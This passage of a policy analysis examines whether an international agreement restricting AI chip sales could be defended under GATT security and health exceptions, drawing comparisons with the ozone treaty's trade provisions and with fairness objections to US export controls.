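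American controls on chip sales to China fit this exception fairly well, since the chips have military uses and the two countries are rivals. A ban on sales to Brazil would be harder to defend. Members would have to argue that uncontrolled AI development is an international emergency, or that the chips might supply a country's armed forces. No panel has yet applied GATT to controls on AI chips, so either argument might fail.

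The choice of exception also affects whether host states would trust the agreement. If members relied on Article XX(b), they would have to treat compliant outsiders fairly, and a host state that kept the rules could expect its supply to continue. Under Article XXI, members could refuse a sale for their own reasons, so compliance would give a host state less assurance of supply.

No state ever brought a trade complaint against Article 4. The OECD attributes this partly to politics, since few governments remained outside and none wanted to attack a treaty that so many had signed. A chip agreement would lack this protection in its early years, when many large buyers might still be outside. Even if those buyers won a case, they might gain little, because the World Trade Organization's appeals body has stopped working, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

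*Rationed Intelligence* objects more broadly to American chip controls, based on the equality of states under the United Nations Charter. When the United States sorted countries into three groups in 2025, those countries had no say in the criteria and no international body to appeal to. A treaty with published conditions and a right of review would answer much of this complaint, although the strongest states would still have the most influence over the conditions. Every party to the ozone treaty had a vote at the meetings that decided which non-parties complied, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would make the final decision.
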